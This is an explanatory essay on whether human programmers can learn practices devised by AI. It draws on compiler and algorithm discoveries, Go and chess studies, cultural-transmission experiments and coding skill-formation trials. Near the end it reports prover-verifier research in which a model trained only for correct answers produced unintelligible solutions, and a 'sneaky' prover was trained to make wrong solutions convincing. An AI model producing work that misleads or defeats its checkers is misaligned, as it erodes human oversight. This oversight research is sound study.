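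Google already had a neural network that made these inlining decisions about as well. On more than ten other programs, the new rule reduced size by an average of 8.79 per cent and the network by 8.52 per cent. But engineers have to train a network and ship it with the compiler, whereas they can review the rule's page or two of C++ and add it to LLVM as they would a colleague's code. Chen and colleagues described the code as ready for this but did not report that LLVM had accepted it. When they used AlphaEvolve to make programs faster rather than smaller, its inlining rule only matched the human one.

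People can learn from readable code. An engineer who studies the scheduling rule can see that a job should take processors and memory in the same proportions as a machine has free, and could apply that idea to another system. It is not clear how often this happens. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) credits the system with "insights" for compilers that made software nearly 9 per cent smaller, but gives no example of engineers using one of its ideas in code they wrote themselves.

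Google's engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve in designing chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. To use it, engineers have to define "better" as a score that a program can calculate, and a careless score will reward the wrong thing. Writing a good score is a demanding new skill that people devised themselves.

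### A theorem from a model

The strongest evidence that people can reuse an AI-made technique comes from theoretical computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of connections that joins every point in a network, such as the cables linking all the theatres in a city. Kruskal's algorithm, which the Brown students had programmed, sorts the possible connections by cost, then goes through them from cheapest to most expensive and adds each one that does not form a loop. When the number of connections doubles, sorting takes more than twice as long. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method whose expected time only doubles in that case, but it relies on random choices. Course notes from the University of Alberta listed finding an equally fast method without random choices as an open problem.

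On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved the problem of finding a minimum spanning tree in deterministic linear time, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

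One part of the method, called Find and Project, identifies connections that cannot be needed. A cable costing 10 is unnecessary if other cables, each costing 10 or less, already link its two ends. To find such cables with less computation, the algorithm chooses a small number of points as portals and replaces many of the connections between ordinary points with connections between their portals, which gives it smaller networks to search. An exact method then handles only the connections that remain.

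Others built on this within days. In *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Bosagh Zadeh (2026) adapted Find and Project to show that 5.824 cost comparisons per connection are always enough. An earlier follow-up by L. Eriksson, dated 27 November, needed 944. For a million connections, the new limit is about 5.8 million comparisons, while Kruskal's algorithm with a standard sort may need almost 19 million. Bosagh Zadeh also proved that, in large enough networks, every algorithm needs more than 1.641 comparisons per connection in the worst case.

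Find and Project is therefore a technique that researchers can apply again, unlike an installed sorting routine. But Bosagh Zadeh used ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to develop the arguments and draft the paper. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning tree result, also acknowledges help from two OpenAI models with some of its proofs. The technique has moved from one paper to another, but it is unclear from the papers how much of it the researchers could now apply without a model.

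Working programmers have little reason to learn the algorithm yet. The figure of 5.8 million counts only comparisons, not the algorithm's other work, and Kruskal's algorithm takes a few dozen lines of code and is fast enough for most networks.

### Names with underscores

Programmers might also pick up habits from AI-written code without anyone teaching them. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *code_transformed*, a study of 22,074 GitHub repositories belonging to research papers from 2020 to 2025. They first had language models solve programming problems and revise human solutions, then compared the results with code people had written before 2020. The models tended to use longer names and "snake case", which joins words with underscores, as in total_price.

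The code in the repositories changed in the same direction. In Python, the share of function names in snake case, which joins words with underscores, rose from 40.7 per cent in early 2023 to 49.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Names also grew longer. Complexity showed no clear trend, and C and C++ changed less than Python. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends began before language models were common. Python's official style guide has long recommended snake case for function names, so the models may be spreading a human convention.

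The rise doesn't show that programmers write differently without AI help. Suppose people use snake case for 40 per cent of their function names and a model uses it for 80 per cent. If the model writes a quarter of the functions, the overall share is 50 per cent, even though nobody has changed their habits.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, tried to separate code written with AI from code written without it. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and, after filtering, kept 19,816 files that AI had helped to write. They identified the functions or files each comment referred to and compared them with code of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. The differences, on more than 50 measures, were much smaller than laboratory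 studies had suggested.

Mao and colleagues think developers use AI carefully in real projects. People who label AI-written code may also be more careful than those who don't. The human code in the comparison was written before the project's first known use of AI, so it cannot show how people write after working with a model.

To detect such a change, researchers would need code that the same people wrote without AI before and after they had used it. In *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs*, Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,066 submissions for an assignment in a Carnegie Mellon University course that banned AI. The assignment stayed essentially the same for ten semesters. Between autumn 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and spring 2025, the average number of lines that students changed between submissions almost tripled, and their finished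 programs became longer. But the researchers suspect that students were pasting in AI-written code despite the ban, and say they cannot establish the cause.

### How quickly coding agents spread

Programmers have adopted AI agents much faster than anything the agents have devised. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 31 per cent of respondents used agents at work at least occasionally, and 38 per cent had no plans to. In an early 2026 survey by Gergely Orosz's newsletter, 55 per cent of about 900 respondents used agents regularly. The newsletter's readers probably follow new tools more closely than most programmers, so the difference between the surveys overstates the growth.

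Repositories provide a check, because many agents sign their commits or leave other traces. In *Agentic Much?*, published in January 2026, Romain Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 16 and 23 per cent of some 129,000 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents. The true share could be higher, since a programmer can commit an agent's work without mentioning it. But a project with traces of an agent may not use one regularly. All these figures are at least ten months old, and agents have improved greatly since. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that agents now appeared to write the great majority of code, but they gave no count.

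The technologies Redwine and Riddle studied took 17 years on average to go from concept to readiness for popularisation. The *ReAct* paper, which had a language model alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking things up, appeared in October 2022, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. If those dates mark the same two stages, agents took less than two and a half years. If the count starts with the first attempts at automatic programming in the 1950s, they took about seventy.

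The spread of agents after their release is less open to dispute. Within about a year, their adoption was within the 10 to 25 per cent range where Rogers placed the take-off. Object orientation was at a similar level in 1996, 29 years after Simula 67. One reason for the difference is that a programmer can install an agent in minutes, try it on one small task, and keep the same language, editor and version control. Learning to write a good specification and to spot mistakes in someone else's code takes much longer, and neither the surveys nor the traces measure how many people have learned to do so.

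## What people have learned from strategies found by machines

The best evidence on whether people can learn new ways of working from machines comes from outside programming. For almost a decade, professional Go players have studied with programs stronger than themselves, and researchers have tried to teach a chess program's ideas to grandmasters. Others have tested in experiments whether people can keep passing on a machine's strategy once the machine is gone.

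### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Players had been developing opening theory for centuries when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016. Programs of similar strength became publicly available the following year.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. To judge each one, they had KataGo, a program stronger than any human, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after both. They then calculated

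quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 56 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 53, the quality is 97.

A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the collection. For example, if an earlier game began with the same nine moves but none began with the same ten, the score is 50. Scores tend to fall over the years because fewer early moves remain untried as the collection grows.

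The quality and novelty of moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then both rose sharply. Before 2016, moves that departed from known sequences were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, so new moves were still no better on average, but the gap had narrowed to 0.09 points.

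### Memorised openings or better judgement

A player could raise both scores by memorising a program's openings without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60 per cent. It rose in moves 21 to 50 as well, although 99 per cent of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that moves copied from a program would be less likely to count as new, and found that the rise in novelty hardly changed.

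These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they do less to rule out memorising smaller pieces. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, which they can use even when the rest of the board is unfamiliar. Someone who had learned twenty of these from a program might play a better 30th move without knowing why it works. There was also no comparison group, because the whole profession gained access to the programs at about the same time.

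In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) compared the first two moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found a smaller effect. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and he called the disruption modest and short-lived. However, his measure compares each period with the one before, so it falls whether players settle on new openings or return to old ones. It also leaves out the next fifty moves, where Shin and colleagues found much of the improvement.

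The later stages of the game changed over a longer period. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to estimate how much the prospects of each group of stones depended on the rest of the board. They combined these estimates into a single measure of tension, which is high when many unsettled areas affect one another. In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level, close to that of a strong program. Better play in general cannot explain the rise, because tension falls as amateurs improve. AlphaGo cannot have started the rise either, because it began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when programs were still weaker than professionals.

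Professionals have also struggled with such positions. In games that either side could still win, 4.4 per cent of their moves lost at least three points, compared with 2.1 per cent for a mixed group of programs. The professionals seem to have learned to play more complicated positions, but not as accurately as the programs do.

Learning from the same programs may also make players more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that the more AI feedback chess players had received, the less varied their openings were as a group. In Go, though, variety had been shrinking since the 1980s as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) therefore warns against attributing such losses of variety to AI alone.

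### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract ideas directly from a program and teach them. The program, AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, had reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

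When AlphaZero examines a position, its neural network turns the board into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, v, and multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added the results to get v · z, a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfied

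v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step of the two lines. For concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality. Keeping v small leaves most of its entries at zero, which removes irrelevant information. The researchers also concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in its training.

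Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice:

1. For teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept had to help more than training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
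2. For novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one example, most strong players would attack Black's exposed king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. This eased the pressure on the king and gave Black time to respond, but it was the only plan that kept White's advantage.

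| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it can't be more than that with four people and about a dozen puzzles each. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, one test could easily have been harder. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the players may have learned the particular concepts, or just that the right answer would probably look strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility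 but think it less likely for champions, who look for unusual ideas anyway.

The researchers also had trouble putting the concepts into words. They described the concept behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. A grandmaster might learn such a concept from examples and still be unable to explain it to a pupil.

### A strategy passed down five generations

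A machine's discovery can outlast the machine only if the people who learned it can teach others. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people recruited online.

Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 points. Every link between points changed the player's score by between −50 and +400, and players could see only the links leading from where they were. Someone who always took the largest immediate reward could score at most 2,000, by collecting 200 points ten times. The links worth 400 lay behind at least three that cost 50 each, so the best possible score was

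3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, machine players took three of the eight places in the first generation. The machines had practised on 1,000 networks, while the people in that generation had practised on six.

From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. For each of four networks, the person watched that player solve it, repeated the moves and then tried it alone. The person then solved four new networks for the next generation to watch. People knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

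Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all fifteen mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and nine of those populations kept it to the end. About 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine.

The strategy weakened as people passed it on. The mixed populations scored 405 points more than the human-only ones in the second generation, but only 229 more in the fifth. Still, many people understood it. They played on networks they had never seen, so copying a list of moves would not have worked. When asked to describe their approach, between 30 and 50 per cent of people in each generation of the mixed populations wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, compared with almost nobody in the human-only populations.

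### Three conditions, and whom to copy

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy can change how people solve problems if it meets three conditions: it is hard for people to discover themselves, they can learn it and teach it to others, and its advantage is easy to see. The last two conditions resemble Rogers's attributes of complexity, relative advantage and observability. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies by themselves but could not learn or pass on those that required a long, exact sequence of actions, so only a narrow range of strategies met the first two conditions.

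In a computer simulation, machine discoveries lasted when people copied the best of five players from the previous generation, but adding machines made no lasting difference when people copied a player at random.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each learner has an 80 per cent chance of picking up the strategy of whoever they copy. If they copy at random from a generation in which three of the eight players are machines, about 30 per cent of the next generation will know the strategy. The share then falls to 24, 19 and 15 per cent in the following three generations. If each learner instead copies the best of five players, almost always at least one of the five knows the strategy, so the share stays near 80 per cent.

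An earlier experiment from the same research centre was less encouraging, because the benefit of learning from an algorithm soon faded. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) also used networks in which an early loss could lead to larger gains. The researchers arranged players in chains of eight and, in half of the chains, put an algorithm in the second position. On networks where avoiding large losses was a mistake, the person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than in the human-only chains. The person after that scored about 13 more, which could have been chance, and then the benefit disappeared, although the researchers had expected it to last.

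| | 2022 experiment | 2026 publication |
|---|---|---|
| People | 177 | 1,155 |
| Whom they copied | The previous player, with no choice | One of five, with scores shown |
| The machine's skill | Tuned to match human scores | Far above human scores |
| What they passed on | A solution to one network | A strategy for new networks |
| Time to learn | One 15-second animation per network | Four networks with the same player |
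| Outcome | Benefit gone after about two people | Strategy kept in 9 of 15 populations |

People in the 2022 experiment copied fewer moves from the algorithm than from humans with equally good scores. They did not know which solutions came from an algorithm, so distrust of machines cannot explain this. They also copied less from human solutions that contained large losses, which suggests they were rejecting moves that looked bad. Because the two experiments differ in many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The simulation is better evidence that choosing whom to copy was important.

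### From games to programming

In the successful experiment, a learner could compare five players by their average scores on similar tasks. A Go player can get KataGo's evaluation of a move within seconds. Programmers have no such score for a practice. If an AI system proposed a new way of dividing the theatre's booking software into parts, the theatre might need a year to see whether faults became rarer. By then, two programmers may have left and the website may have doubled in size. After decades of studies, researchers still disagree about test-driven development. If programmers cannot tell which team is doing best, choosing a team to copy becomes much like choosing at random, and random choice was what made machine discoveries disappear in the simulation.

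A Go player can also change style without asking anyone, while the theatre's programmers would all have to agree on how to divide their software. "Accept early losses to reach larger gains" is a single idea, whereas Extreme Programming had about a dozen practices, and many companies kept only the easiest.

Programmers may find it easier to learn from machines than the people in these studies did. The people in the 2026 study only watched moves, and the grandmasters saw only moves and solutions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that newer models can explain their reasoning in English, which may help people learn from surprising moves. Thomas Eisenmann, one of the lead researchers on the 2026 study, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries people can understand may help them develop new skills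 instead of making them more dependent.

People may have no reason to learn from a machine, however, if they can use its results directly. Brinkmann and colleagues class AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a discovery that people can use but have not learned. It predicts these shapes far better than people do, but it has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Much the same is true of AlphaDev's sorting routines for most programmers. Go and chess professionals can't leave the work to a machine, because tournament rules forbid them to consult one during a game.

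## Could a practice devised by AI take hold among human programmers?

Programmers could benefit from a practice devised by AI without learning it, just as they sort lists with AlphaDev's routines without knowing how they work. So whether a practice has taken hold depends on how much of it people have to learn.

### Gift cards in three pieces

Suppose a theatre wants to accept gift cards. A programmer would normally open one pull request, perhaps with 400 changed lines in six files. Now suppose an AI system that has studied thousands of projects proposes another method. The team keeps a list of facts that must always hold. The author splits each change into pieces that can each break at most one of these facts, and reviewers check each piece only for cases that break that fact.

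| Piece | Fact it could break | What a reviewer might try |
|---|---|---|
| Paying with a card | A card's balance never falls below 0 | Two purchases at the same moment |
| Combining card and cash | Payments add up to the order's total | A refund for half the order |
| Showing the balance | None | Code that does more than display |

A programmer can learn this method at three levels. The easiest is working under it, where an agent splits the change and the programmer reviews the pieces as they arrive. Judging the method is harder, because the programmer has to notice that the agent put refund code in the display piece, or that the list omits expired cards, and decide whether the method is worth the trouble. The hardest is carrying it out without AI, by taking the 400 lines, naming the facts and making the split by hand.

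People can sometimes use a method without being able to explain it. In the network experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, players wrote down their strategies, but the next generation saw only their moves. Most of the mixed populations still kept the machine's strategy.

### Human limits and machine methods

Many earlier practices, such as structured programming and IBM's one-page units of code, compensated for the limits of human memory and attention. AI models have different limits, so a method that suits them may not suit people. An agent might check a change against 300 facts at once, more than any human reviewer could keep in mind.

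People and models have measurably different needs in code layout. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, removed indentation, spaces and line breaks from programs wherever the language allowed it, then asked ten models to fill in missing code. This cut the number of input tokens, the fragments of text that models process and customers pay for, by 24.5 per cent on average. The models performed about as well as before. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 79.1 per cent of the problems with the usual layout and 80.0 per cent without it.

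However, Pan and colleagues also built a converter that switches between the two layouts in a fraction of a second, so people and models can each use the one that suits them. Beyond layout, clear code structure seems to help both. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (January 2026) reports that medium-sized models broke programs less often when they restructured code that scored well on a measure of maintainability based on what people find easy to understand. Larger models may depend less on tidy code, and the study had few samples of very bad code.

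This favors methods that improve a program's structure, but a reviewer can't hold 300 facts in memory, even with a converter. The gift-card method would suit people because each reviewer considers one fact at a time.

### Why learn what an agent already does?

A programmer whose agent splits changes well has little reason to learn how to do it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code. Others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

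The agent users finished faster and more accurately than the chatbot users, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Those who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand it least. When everyone had to extend their program without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better than the chatbot users overall, and worse than those whose first version had been equally accurate. People still preferred the agent, although they said they understood less with it.

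Marks may not reward understanding either. In the Carnegie Mellon course that Zhang and colleagues studied, nearly all students got full marks on the unchanged assignment before and after ChatGPT appeared, so the marks could not show whether students were learning less.

Institutions can create a reason to learn by testing people without AI, as Go tournaments do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that does not enforce limits on AI. Stronger signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The study suggests that qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it, so the result doesn't prove that the prospect of a contest made people learn. An employer could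 also select such people with an interview that bans AI, but would still have to give them a reason to keep up the skill afterwards.

### The skill-formation trial

Even programmers who want to learn may learn less when AI can do the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes them as mostly junior, though 29 had at least seven years of coding experience.

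After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a routine that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions. The researchers told participants that a quiz would follow, but also told them to work as fast as possible. The quiz, which everyone took without AI, had 14 questions worth a total of 27 points and covered concepts, reading code and finding errors.

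The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than the 17 implied by those averages. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

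The gap was widest on debugging questions. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people how the library works.

From screen recordings, they sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
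| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly above the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 per cent. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so it was probably the effort to understand that preserved learning. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. The groups were also tiny, and participants worked with only one library for about an hour and took the quiz straight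 afterwards.

In other experiments, too, people remembered less of what AI wrote for them. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 people write one small program by hand and another with an AI chat, then planted errors in both. On average, people found 11 per cent more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and worked 20 per cent faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 12 of the 29 students who had used ChatGPT could not recall a single line of the code, compared with one of the 26 who had worked without it.

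People's own effort may matter more to learning a skill than how often they ask AI for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who made more independent effort tended to gain more skill, while the number of requests to the AI made no difference after controlling for effort and initial ability.

### Models that change within months

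Methods devised by AI may also go out of date before people learn them. Zhang and colleagues describe how, within several years, programmers went from writing most code themselves to having agents write it. Even the trial of Trio tested a chat assistant rather than an agent. By the time the theatre knows whether its new way of splitting changes works, a new model might no longer make the mistakes the method was meant to catch.

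Fast change is a stronger objection to methods that work around a model's weaknesses than to methods based on what the software has to do. A rule that exists only because one model handles long files badly will become useless when a better model arrives, but a list of facts about seats and payments would remain useful for as long as the theatre sells tickets. IBM's programming librarians are a precedent, since the shared record they kept outlived their job.

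### A tutor for every programmer

An AI system that proposes a method could also lower the knowledge barrier by teaching it, as Floyd did for Knuth. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools.

Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI right afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

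The results for programming are less clear. Iris, an AI tutor at the Technical University of Munich, gives hints rather than solutions. Its *Study Results* describe a 2026 trial in which students did a 90-minute programming exercise. The average score was 72 per cent with ChatGPT, 58 per cent with Iris and 30 per cent without AI, but all three groups learned about the same amount. The analysis included only 275 of the original 452 participants, which makes the comparison less reliable.

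*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues) reports a longer trial with 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei. All of them took a five-month Python course with the same AI tutor, but for half of them an algorithm chose practice problems to match their progress. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. Because both groups had the tutor, the trial shows the benefit of choosing problems well but doesn't show whether the tutor itself helped. According to The Hechinger Report, even tutors designed to withhold answers have not consistently done better than ordinary study.

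Better designs may change this. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) includes a debugging partner for Python that explains errors without writing the graded code. But people also have to keep using a practice after they learn it, and most students of the Personal Software Process did not keep using theirs.

### Work that people can check

People can judge a model's work only if they can follow it. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found AI-written code about as readable overall as human code, though with different problems. But rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder to follow. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model this way on school mathematics (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). It got more answers right, but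 its written solutions became largely unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones, and the cycle repeated. By the end, the helpful solutions were correct more often than the original model's, and people could check them just as well.

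A model trained only for correctness still did better. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give its accuracy as 80 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the checkable method. This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax. They avoided nearly all of it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form. Accuracy was 57.0 per cent before the rewriting and 56.9 per cent after it. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

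A similar approach has worked for code. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for bug fixes that were both correct and similar to human ones. The model's accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent and its edits stayed small, whereas training for correctness alone tended to produce models that rewrote whole functions.

These methods could make each piece of the gift-card change easier to review, but they might not teach anyone how to split the next change, because a person can check a solution without knowing how the model found it.

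### Defaults before understanding

A tool could also require the method before anyone understood it. The theatre's hosting site could reject any change that an agent had not split, just as it can block changes that fail their tests. Some programmers would accept this. One developer in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) said that AI had made them "more willing to use new tooling I don't understand".

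Earlier defaults are only partly comparable, because the people who built them, such as Java's designers, understood the practice. If nobody understands why the agent splits changes as it does, programmers can't tell when to make an exception. The site can also require a reviewer's approval without ensuring that the reviewer has thought about the change.

The attributes that helped or hindered earlier practices suggest how far the gift-card method might spread at each level:

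| Attribute | Working under it | Judging it | Doing it without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Less to review at a time | Fewer bad splits, a benefit people seldom see | Small while the agent works |
| Compatibility | Fits pull requests | Fits code review | Requires a new habit of listing facts |
| Complexity | Low | Moderate, requires knowing the theatre's rules | High |
| Trialability | One change | One change | One small change, at the cost of an afternoon |
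| Observability | High, everyone sees the pieces | Low | Low, an agent's split looks the same |

By this comparison, working under the method could spread as automated tests did, but splitting changes by hand would probably stay as rare as test-driven development.

### Understanding or checking

Some researchers think that people must still understand code to oversee AI. Shen and Tamkin argue that people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find its errors, and may never learn how if AI does the work while they are still learning. Balepur and colleagues add that agents are sometimes unavailable, that programmers have to explain their code to others, and that understanding it helps them prevent disasters such as a deleted database. Oertel and colleagues compare missing understanding to a debt that comes due when the AI fails and programmers must take over.

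Others put more weight on checking. Kirchner and colleagues write that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high, and Kleppmann expects people to stop reading code that a machine has proved correct. Either way, people would still have to judge whether a solution is wrong or a specification is weak.

The disagreement is mainly about how much a person has to understand to make a check reliable. A proof checker could confirm, without anybody reading the code, that a theatre's gift cards never have a negative balance. But if nobody had listed the rule that refunds go back to the card used for the purchase, the software could give refunds in cash and still pass every check. To catch that, a reviewer would need to know how the theatre handles refunds, but not how to split a code change by hand.
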